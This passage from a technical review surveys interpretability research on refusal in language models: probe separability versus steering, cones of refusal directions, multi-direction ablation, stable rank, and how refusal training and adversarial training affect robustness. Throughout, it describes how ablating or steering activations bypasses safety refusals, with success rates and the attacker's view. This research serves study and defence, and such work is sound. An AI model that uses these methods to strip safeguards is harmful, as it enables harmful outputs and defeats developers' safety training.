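where tᵢ is the correct token for prompt i, and 1[·] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Since W_U comes from the model itself, the measure has no probe weights that could fit accidental differences between the classes.

If we ignore the later layers, adding a vector d to an activation changes the logits by roughly W_U d. If this raises the target token's logit relative to the others, the model should become more likely to produce that token. The approximation should be most accurate near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

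Billa compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Within each model, a concept's highest A_lin across layers correlated with its largest steering effect at ρ = 0.86–0.91.

Part of that correlation is a floor effect. Many concepts had an A_lin near zero and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation but doesn't show that A_lin can rank the steerable concepts. When Billa kept only concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three. Each figure is based on 9 to 14 concepts. The correlation also depended on standardising the tasks. Across the original five kinds of task, which differed in format and number of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

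Two of the concepts show that A_lin can help predict when steering will fail, but a higher value doesn't guarantee that it will work. The concept closest to harmfulness was whether something is dangerous or safe. In the Gemma model, which had no chat training, its A_lin was zero and steering changed the probability of the target answer by just 0.001. A_lin was higher, at 0.27, for whether a number is odd or even, but steering still changed the probability by less than 0.01. The steering vector favoured more than 13,000 other tokens over "odd".

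Billa's demonstration on refusal used separability instead, because a refusal has no single correct token. The 0.945 correlation mentioned earlier comes from this demonstration, which used 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. The correlation covers only eight layers of one model, and anything else that rises with depth could have produced it.

The demonstration's result is still the opposite of the results on factual tasks, because ordinary separability did track steering across layers. The evidence for output alignment comes from single-token answers, and nobody in this work tested whether output alignment predicts refusal steering better than separability does.

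### Refusals that come from ignorance

A model can also decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer. This kind of refusal doesn't come from safety training, so studies of it apply to refusals of harmful requests only by analogy. But they include some of the clearest cases where a perfect probe's direction doesn't control refusal.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model on questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and matched questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000 from an early layer onwards, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

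The researchers built a direction that produces a refusal by taking the output matrix rows for words that typically open a refusal and subtracting the rows for words that open an ordinary answer. They built a detection direction in the same way, from words that open cautious and confident answers. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12. A second detection direction, the difference in mean activations between invented and real things, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

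The difference in means detected invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and give more made-up answers. The detection direction built from words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Removing that direction's component from the activations hardly changed the model's prediction, so the direction could influence the output without the model's usual answer depending on it.

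Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a probe and a steering direction doesn't predict steerability. They also studied whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks. One direction both detected and controlled this behaviour, which was easy to steer, but a separate detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction.

The comparison across models supports the same conclusion. In four models, the cosine between the directions built from words was between 0.12 and 0.20, yet Llama refused every question about something invented, Qwen refused about 40%, and Gemma usually made up an answer. The formatting behaviour was different in that the direction that controlled it also detected it. For questions about invented things, the refusal direction was only a moderate detector, with an AUC of about 0.7.

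The choice of words limits how informative the figure of 0.12 is. Both directions had "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, which creates some alignment by construction.

Galeone and colleagues also rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. On new questions, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the unrotated direction on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the rotation helped.

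In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared several estimates of the direction for this kind of refusal in a small Qwen model. The probe's direction and the mean difference were 63° apart. Kazei suggests that the mean difference reflected topic and date, since every refusal in the data was to a question about events after the model's training cutoff.

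Steering took smaller pushes along directions derived from the model's output than along those derived from labelled activations. How well a direction separated refusals from wrong answers did not predict its effect. One version of the probe separated the classes as well as any other estimate but had the least effect. This fits the formula for steering, in which the effect is greatest when ŵ points along a, the direction the later layers respond to.

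The size of the effect also depended on how success was measured. In an experiment on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, the strongest push along the probe's direction made every reply open like a refusal, so scoring only the first token would have shown complete success. But only 30% of the full replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening, without changing its activations, had about the same result.

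A probe can seemingly read some properties that no direction controls. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct, and none consistently helped on new questions. The direction trained by reinforcement learning raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. Kazei also found no direction that made answers correct.

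Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal but may lack the fact needed for a correct answer. By the same reasoning, safety refusals should be relatively easy to steer in both directions, since a model that refuses a harmful request can often produce the answer. Kazei did not test whether refusals from ignorance and refusals of harmful requests use the same direction.

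## How many directions refusal uses

Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. Later papers have reported that refusal uses several directions, or that it isn't linear at all. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the papers test different claims:

- Refusal is linearly readable if a flat boundary separates the activations of prompts the model refuses from those it answers.
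- Refusal is one-dimensional if adding or removing one direction is enough to turn it on or off.
- Refusal is linear but many-dimensional if several directions contribute to it and removing one leaves the others working.
- Refusal is non-linear if what triggers it has a curved shape in activation space that no fixed set of directions can describe.

Linear readability is compatible with all the other claims. A feature can also have many dimensions and still be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites a clarification by Olah and Jermyn that linearity depends on whether features add and scale like vectors. Language models do represent numbers non-linearly, on a helix.

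### Two toy examples

Refusal can depend on several directions even when one direction separates the classes perfectly. We can extend the earlier two-dimensional example by adding an equal number of harassment requests. Malware, fraud and harassment requests are now at (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4), harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0), and the model again refuses if any number is above 1. The AUC along the difference in means is still 1, but ablating that direction moves the malware requests to (2.67, −1.33, −1.33), so the model still refuses them. The same is true of the other two kinds. Ablating the malware axis stops only the malware refusals. To stop all refusals, an attacker has to remove all three axes.

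Many directions can also remove refusal when the model's decision depends on a single score. Suppose harmless prompts are at (0, 0), harmful ones are at (2, 2), and the model refuses if the two numbers add up to more than 3. Ablating the first axis leaves harmful prompts at (0, 2), with a sum of 2, so the model complies. Ablating the second axis, or any direction between the two, also works. Adding 4 along either axis makes the model refuse harmless prompts.

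"Refusal uses several directions" can therefore mean that an attacker has to remove several directions together, which makes refusal harder to remove, or that removing any one of several is enough, which makes it easier.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The regions are cones:

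R = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0},

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors. In the example with the sum, the directions between the two axes form a two-dimensional cone.

The researchers used seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time, and used the StrongREJECT classifier to score the models' replies to harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but more of the sampled directions failed to suppress refusal as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider and fit more perpendicular directions.

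Each test ablated only one direction, so the cones show that many directions can each be ablated to bypass refusal, but not that ablating one is too few. Ablating the ordinary difference in means had a success rate of 53–80% across the seven models, and ablating a single direction optimised for its effect on refusal had almost the same range.

A cone also doesn't prove that the model has several refusal mechanisms. If the later layers respond along the same line as the mean difference, the earlier removal formula implies that ablating a direction at angle θ to that line removes cos²θ of the gap in refusal scores. For mutually perpendicular directions, these shares add up to at most 1, so five equally effective ones would remove at most 20% each. Removing 20% could be enough to stop refusals in a model that only just refuses, but a single mechanism is a less plausible explanation for a cone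 in models that refuse firmly.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating v doesn't change an activation's component along u:

uᵀ(h − vvᵀh) = uᵀh.

But this holds only at the point of the edit, since later layers compute their outputs from the changed activation. Suppose an activation has components of 3 along v and 2 along u, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the u component. The u component normally rises to 3.5, but it stays at 2 if someone ablates v first.

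Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if, at every layer considered,

cos(h, u) = cos(h₋ᵥ, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h₋ᵤ, v),

where h₋ᵥ is the activation when v has been ablated throughout the network, and h₋ᵤ is the same for u.

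They trained several directions to meet this condition approximately, each independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. Ablating any of them worked better than ablating a random vector, though each new direction tended to work less well than the last. In the smaller Gemma model, ablating more directions together steadily raised the success rate, but it took four to do better than ablating the difference in means alone. They could also weaken the first of these directions by adding text to the prompt, so it is not just an artefact of editing activations.

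This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal. It is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because the test compares how strongly each direction is present, not what later layers do with it. In the example with the sum, neither number affects the other, but both contribute to the same decision. The researchers also optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

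### One main direction with several inputs

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what changes when a model learns to refuse. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request. They then fitted the matrix W and offset b that best predicted each activation after training from the one before it:

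h_after ≈ W h_before + b.

A singular value decomposition of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, splits the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The effective rank is the smallest number of these directions that accounts for a chosen share of the squared singular values. With ordinary fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the early layers, peaked past the middle of the network, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference optimisation, it was still rising at the last layer.

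The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and the fine-tuned model could no longer refuse once it was removed. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and made refusal less likely, while another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Removing a third stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but didn't affect its refusals of the others. Refusals also fell when Pan and colleagues suppressed most of the smaller directions and left the largest alone.

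These results suggest that several signals feed into one main direction, which would explain why removing that direction works so well. However, the method captures only what fine-tuning changed. If the model could already recognise toxic content, for example, that ability might not appear among the directions.

### Models where one direction is not enough

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppressed refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. The 8-billion-parameter model answered more than half of the harmful prompts only after at least three directions were removed. This result may depend on how the direction is chosen, because Brugere and colleagues got a harm score of 0.65 from a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters by editing its weights along one direction.

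In *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), ablating several related directions worked better than ablating the difference in means. For one model, the success rate was 26% with several directions and 5% with one. The paper suggests that the single direction did poorly because the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were close together. If so, weak separation coincided with failed removal in this case, although about three-quarters of the attacks failed even with several directions.

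*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for 80% of the variation in activations. Refusals of harmless requests needed more than refusals of harmful ones. This is only suggestive evidence of how many directions refusal uses, because activations also vary with topic and wording, so a direction can account for a lot of variation without affecting refusal.

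The number of directions may depend partly on the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* associates varied refusal openings with a higher stable rank, which is close to 1 when one direction dominates.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests that are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities, as well as harmful ones, but most of this work treats refusal as a response to harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal. Six concerned safety or content policy, two concerned the model's limitations, two concerned unclear requests, and one was over-refusal of harmless prompts. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts per class, using Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

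In the Gemma model, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for unclear requests or limitations.

The researchers then steered each model along each direction. Their 200 test prompts were half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each. Steering raised both rates to at least 85% in all three models for every direction except the one for incomplete requests, which had weaker effects in Llama and Qwen. Directions can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything, but the trade-off between the two rates was also similar at lower strengths. The style of refusal did vary. Some directions produced statements that the model isn't human, for example, while others led to moral objections or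 expressions of confusion.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but models still refused about 30–50% of requests that were unclear, exceeded their abilities or treated them as human. On a combined pool of harmful prompts, the direction from the main safety category reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. A direction computed from a mix of all 11 categories reversed 81.1%, 87.1% and 69.5% respectively. The 1.8% is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ablation removed nearly all safety refusals.

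A simple geometric model can explain why steering transfers between categories better than ablation does. Suppose each category's direction is a unit vector with a shared part and a part unique to that category, and any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Each direction then has a cosine of about 0.71 with the shared direction, so steering along any of them moves the activations equally far along the shared direction. If refusal depends only on the shared direction, ablating one category's direction removes the whole gap in refusal scores for that category but only half the gap for any other. Ablating the average of all 11 directions removes the whole gap for every category.

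Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features, and found some evidence that different kinds of refusal have a part in common. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to certain topics or styles.

### Measuring steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Each added direction should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. Their score is the share of replies that show the intended change and are still coherent.

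They tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using one, two, three or five directions. For refusals that come from safety training, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For refusal in general contexts, they compared a refusing answer with a helpful answer to the same harmless question. Each set had 200 pairs.

To test whether the directions could cause refusal, the researchers added them while the models answered 50 harmless questions. To test whether removing them could prevent refusal, they ablated them on four sets of 50 prompts:

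- harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything

One direction was enough both to cause safety refusals and to suppress them in the first two sets, and adding more made little difference. Several different directions worked about equally well, which fits the finding that refusal directions form cones. But ablating the safety directions had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything.

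For refusal in general contexts, even five directions were not enough. Ablation was ineffective in Llama on all four sets. In Qwen it changed refusal but also made many replies incoherent.

The contrast between the two kinds of refusal may come partly from how the researchers found the directions. They took the safety directions from activations on prompts, but the general ones from activations at the end of completed answers. A direction that separates completed refusals from completed helpful answers may not be the one that makes the model refuse. Five directions found this way failed, but a different five might work. The result for safety refusals is stronger because the intervention worked, though it covers only two fairly small models.

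### Refusal as an affine function

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that researchers should measure the strength of refusal from a reference point instead of from zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant accounts for the reference point. Their edit adds a steering term to the affine variant of ablation described earlier:

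h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + r̂r̂ᵀm + αr,

where r is the difference in means and m is the average harmless activation. With α = 0 this is the earlier variant, and with α = 1 the component along r equals the harmful average.

Two models with equal separability can react very differently to the same ablation. In the toy model from the start, the harmless and harmful averages along the refusal direction were 1.4 and 6.4, so setting the component to zero moved it only slightly below the harmless average. If the averages were 50 and 55, zero would be below the harmless average by ten times the gap between the classes, far outside the model's normal range. But d′ and AUC would be the same in both cases, because adding a constant to every activation doesn't change how well the classes separate.

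Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten models, with another language model judging whether each reply was a refusal. The clearest benefit was in an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it produce nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent answers. Across models, the affine edit made refusal depend less on the prompt and more on α than additive steering did. But its control over refusal was imperfect, and a more thorough method of linear erasure often made that control worse. The researchers left open whether removing refusal completely would need non-linear methods.

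An affine description of refusal is still one-dimensional, because it corrects the reference point without adding directions. The correction doesn't always make removing refusal more effective, since the affine edit lowered the harm score in three of the eight undefended models that Brugere and colleagues attacked.

### Is refusal non-linear?

The claim that refusal is non-linear often traces back to *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, in which Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) reduced the activations of six small models to a few dimensions with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA is linear and keeps the directions with the most variation, while t-SNE and UMAP are non-linear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. The researchers then measured how well harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, using a score where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very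 strong separation. Each model's best score was between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

Hildebrandt and colleagues rely entirely on visualisation and clustering. They report no interventions, so their results can't show what controls refusal. The results are also weak evidence about how refusal can be read from the activations. PCA doesn't use labels for which prompts are harmful, and it may discard a low-variation direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve local neighbourhoods, so they can produce tighter clusters even when a flat boundary already separates the original activations. The harmful prompts also split into smaller clusters, but these could reflect different topics.

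Interventions provide better evidence. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) found that a learned non-linear edit bypassed refusal in two models where the same edit restricted to a linear form almost completely failed. But ordinary linear methods also worked in those models, so the result doesn't show that bypassing refusal requires a non-linear edit. Stronger evidence would be a model in which every reasonable linear edit fails and a non-linear one succeeds on new prompts without damaging other abilities.

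### What each claim implies for removing one direction

| Claim about refusal | Effect of removing one direction |
|---|---|
| Linearly readable | Unknown, because the direction that separates the classes may not control refusal |
| One-dimensional | Refusal should disappear if the direction is accurate and the edit doesn't push activations outside their normal range |
| Many-dimensional, with signals that add up | Refusal may disappear if the remaining signals fall below the threshold |
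| Many-dimensional, with signals that each suffice | Some kinds of refusal should survive |
| Non-linear | The effect should depend on where each activation starts, so success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another |

The evidence mostly suggests that small and medium-sized open models refuse plainly harmful requests through one dominant direction, with other signals feeding into it or adding to it. In these models, separability may help an attacker estimate that direction, but it can't show how many directions the attacker would need. Finding that number requires removing directions and measuring refusal separately for each kind of request, because an average can hide a category in which the edit didn't change refusal.

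## How refusal training shapes the geometry

One direction dominates refusal in many models, which is surprising because developers train them to refuse requests about malware, fraud, weapons and much else. One possible cause is that most refusals in the training data begin the same way, whatever the request. Training a model to begin with a particular word pushes its activations in a direction that depends largely on that word.

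### Refusals that open alike

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". *From Threat to Tool* (2025) examined safe answers from three model families to 2,000 harmful prompts. In Llama 3.1, the ten most common openings all began with "I can't" and accounted for 1,119 answers. Qwen models often began with "I'm sorry", while Mistral models tended to begin with "It's important to note".

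Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model and found that their next-token probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of an answer. When they made the base Llama model begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly has to teach it to start one.

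The training signal is weaker for tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − p). At the start of an answer, p might be 0.01 for a refusal's first word, giving a derivative of −0.99. Later in the refusal, p might be 0.9, giving a derivative of −0.1. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that the signal fades in this way under both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, provided that the base model is almost certain of the later tokens. In the two base Llama models they measured, the later probabilities were closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the later tokens still contribute, although the first few matter most.

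### From the first token to a shared push

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets traces the loss on the first token back to the activations. Each token k has an output vector wₖ, and the model computes the token's logit from the final activation h as wₖᵀh, plus a constant. For a refusal that opens with token r, the loss and its gradient are

ℓ = −log p(r), and ∇ℓ = −w_r + Σ pₖwₖ.

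Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation in the direction w_r − Σ pₖwₖ, towards the output vector of the refusal's opening token and away from the average output vector of the tokens the model currently expects. Only the average depends on the prompt, so thousands of refusals that share an opening push activations in nearly the same direction, whatever the requests were about.

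Suppose each activation has two numbers and there are three possible opening words: "I" with the output vector (2, 0), "No" with (0, 2) and "Sure" with (−1, −1). If a model is almost certain to begin with "Sure", its average output vector is about (−1, −1). Training on a refusal that opens with "I" then pushes the activation by about (2, 0) − (−1, −1) = (3, 1), whether the request is about malware or fraud. If the fraud refusals open with "No" instead, they push it by about (1, 3). The cosine between these pushes is about 0.6, because both move the activation away from "Sure".

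But training changes a model's weights directly and its activations only indirectly. To a first approximation, one training step changes an activation by −ηJJᵀ∇ℓ, where η is the step size and J describes how the activation responds to each weight. The factor JJᵀ differs between prompts and can make the activation move in a different direction from −∇ℓ. Labunets therefore also took one small training step per prompt in a finished chat model, OLMo-2-1B, and recorded how the activations moved.

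Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the model's existing refusal direction on average, most clearly in the middle of the network. Steps towards compliant answers moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first token explains a good part of the direction but not all. Steps towards random English words also moved activations away from refusal, which suggests that the direction partly encodes the usual opening word. Because this model could already refuse, the test shows that more refusal training would reinforce the direction, but not that the original training created it.

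### Stable rank

Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of pushes is. If the pushes are the rows of a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, then

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Each squared singular value is the total squared length of the rows along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction, and 8 if they are spread equally over eight perpendicular directions.

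Labunets works this out exactly for the opening tokens. Let E have one row for each of N refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 where a refusal opens with that token and zeros elsewhere. No refusal opens with two tokens at once, so EᵀE is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the number of times each opening occurs. These counts are the squared singular values, and they add up to N. The stable rank is therefore N divided by the largest count:

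sr(E) = 1 / (largest share of any opening).

| Opening tokens in the training refusals | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 100% | 1 |
| One common opening, the rest all different | 90% | 1.1 |
| One common opening, the rest all different | 50% | 2 |
| Eight equally common openings | 12.5% | 8 |
| Sixteen equally common openings | 6.25% | 16 |

Only the most common opening matters, so adding a hundred rare openings to a dataset has almost no effect if one opening still has a 90% share. Rephrasing may not help either, because "I can't", "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" all start with the token "I". By this measure, the Llama-2-7B-Chat answers collected by Qi and colleagues had a stable rank of at most 1.04.

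The pushes are more concentrated than the openings because they share a movement away from what the model was going to write. In the toy example, if half the refusals open with "I" and half with "No", the openings have a stable rank of 2, while the pushes (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a stable rank of 1.25. Labunets found something similar by pairing 80 fixed prompts with openings drawn from pools of 1 to 16. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the last layer's gradients rose a little and soon levelled off, though in a middle layer it was about 2.3 times as high as in the last.

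Stable rank also has a close connection to separability. Labunets measures it on refusal residuals, which are the harmful activations minus the average harmless activation. Their average is the difference in means, μ. If T is the total variance of the harmful activations, the squared lengths of N residuals add up to N(‖μ‖² + T), and at least N‖μ‖² of that lies along μ. It follows that

sr ≤ 1 + T/‖μ‖² = 1 + 1/(2·SNR),

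where the last step assumes that both classes have the same total variance. The two sides are nearly equal if no single direction accounts for much of the variance. A stable rank of 1.5 then corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1, and a stable rank of 3 to about 0.25. The OLMo residuals had stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3.

So "more concentrated refusals are easier to remove" roughly means that refusals with a higher SNR are easier to remove. A claim about d′ would be different, because d′ ignores variation perpendicular to μ.

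### Varied openings and the refusal drop

Labunets tested the link with ablation in two ways. The simpler test left the OLMo model unchanged and varied the prompts. It used nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The number of different opening tokens in each set's reference answers ranged from 1 to 16. Sets with more opening tokens had residuals with a higher stable rank. In those sets, ablation also increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less.

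This is only an association. The model's training was the same throughout, and its own refusals varied much less than the reference answers. Prompts whose reference answers open differently may also cover more topics, which would raise the stable rank even if the opening words had no effect.

The second test varied the training. Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer, using refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each equally common. To compare the models fairly, Labunets used each one's first checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) that refused at least 60% of the questions. The models trained on more openings had residuals with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals.

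Labunets provides better evidence that varied openings make refusal harder to remove, but the experiment was small. Labunets followed the 8-opening and 16-opening models through training and found maximum refusal drops of 0.55 and 0.375, respectively. With 40 questions, that is a difference of seven refusals between two training runs, which could be chance. The drop also shrank in both models as training continued, although the openings stayed the same, so the amount of training matters too.

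Both tests used the same prompts to estimate the refusal direction and to measure the effect of removing it. This favours the attacker and does not show how well the directions would work on new prompts. The tests also covered only one model, with about a billion parameters, and removed only one direction at a time. An attacker who removes several directions might undo much of the benefit, and a model with a cone of refusal directions may have many single directions that work for the attacker.

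Varying the openings of training refusals can also make a model refuse fewer harmless prompts. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 refusals, then tested them on harmless prompts that sound harmful. When the training refusals began with a standard refusal sentence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39% and 41% of the harmless prompts in two benchmarks. With 15 different refusal sentences, it answered 55% in both, and it still answered only 2% of harmful prompts.

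Both the content of the refusal sentence and its repetition seem to matter. When Kim and Kim removed the sentence and trained only on the explanation that followed it, the Llama model answered 71% and 60% of the harmless prompts. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every explanation reduced these rates to 44% and 46%. A model may learn to associate a fixed opening with superficial features of the prompts, such as alarming words. Kim and Kim did not test ablation, so these results don't show whether models trained on varied sentences would also keep more refusals after it.

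### Similar geometry with different refusal drops

Labunets also compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, which the Allen Institute for AI released from each stage of the model's training. The base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, and ablation had almost no effect on it. The checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning refused nearly all of them, as did the three later checkpoints, which followed preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

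From the supervised checkpoint onwards, the refusal directions were very similar to the final model's, and the stable ranks largely overlapped. By the relation above, the SNR was probably similar too. Yet refusal dropped substantially less at the supervised checkpoint than at the later ones. If the direction and its stable rank determined how easily refusal could be removed, the drops should have been about the same.

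This is evidence against the idea that geometry fully predicts how easily refusal can be removed. Labunets makes the related point that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction influences refusal. However, we can't tell from the checkpoints which later stage made refusal easier to remove, because the stages differed in data, objectives and amount of training.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap between two models that different developers had trained from the same Llama base model. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other was Meta's finished chat model. Ablating each model's own refusal direction cut the supervised model's refusal rate from 99% to 79% and the chat model's from 98% to 1%, measured by counting stock refusal phrases in answers to 100 harmful prompts.

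Adding the supervised model's refusal direction made that model refuse every harmless request, and ablating the same direction in the chat model cut refusals to 36%. A bad estimate of the direction therefore doesn't easily explain the supervised model's resistance. The direction was enough to cause refusals in the supervised model, but most of that model's refusals didn't depend on the direction.

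Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised model was more inclined to refuse. When they added the base model's refusal direction to it, it refused 85% of harmless requests, even though that direction had a very low cosine similarity with its own. If a small push is enough to trigger a refusal, whatever signal remains after ablation may be enough too. Measures of separability can't detect this difference in how readily models refuse.

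### Safety training during pretraining

Developers can also try to make a model safer during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) compared six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. One was trained on unfiltered text and another on text that a classifier had rated safe. The other four added unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, either alone or with tags marking harmful content, example refusals, or both. The researchers removed one direction from each model's activations and had GPT-5 judge the answers to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

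The version that combined everything kept the most refusals and changed least. The version with rewritten passages but no tags or example refusals refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but answered many of them afterwards. Adding either tags or example refusals reduced this loss.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the easiest to undo. They have no direct test of this, because none of the six versions was trained on example refusals without filtered and rewritten text. The closest evidence comes from ordinary chat models without safety pretraining. GLM-4, Llama 3.3 and the standard version of the same small model lost many of their refusals, but Qwen3 lost none. The results are therefore better evidence for combining methods than for the claim that refusal training is fragile.

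The researchers suggest that combining methods spreads the safety signal over more features, but they did not measure stable rank or separability. They also report subtracting each class's own average from its activations before looking for the direction of greatest variation. If they did exactly this, they removed the difference between the class averages, so a model that kept refusing may have lost a direction that had little to do with refusal.

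### Adversarial training and a model's own direction

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer even when someone disturbs its computation. In latent adversarial training, the disturbance δ is added to the activations at an intermediate layer:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

Here f is the part of the network before the disturbance, g is the part after it, θ is the weights of both, and L is the loss. For each prompt xᵢ with correct answer yᵢ, training finds the disturbance up to size ε that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance. Embedding adversarial training applies the same method to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

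Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training concentrated the refusal signal in Llama-2-7B-Chat, although they had expected it to disperse the signal. They took the differences between paired harmful and harmless activations and measured how much of the variation each singular direction accounted for. The first two directions accounted for about 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding adversarial training.

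The next table gives refusal rates on 520 harmful prompts after ablation. The stable rank column is 1 divided by the first direction's share, which is correct if the shares are computed from squared singular values.

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Share of first direction | Stable rank | Refusal without its own direction | Refusal without the latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
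| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 1.8 | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Original | 49% | 2.0 | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 44% | 2.3 | 38.1% | 13.7% |

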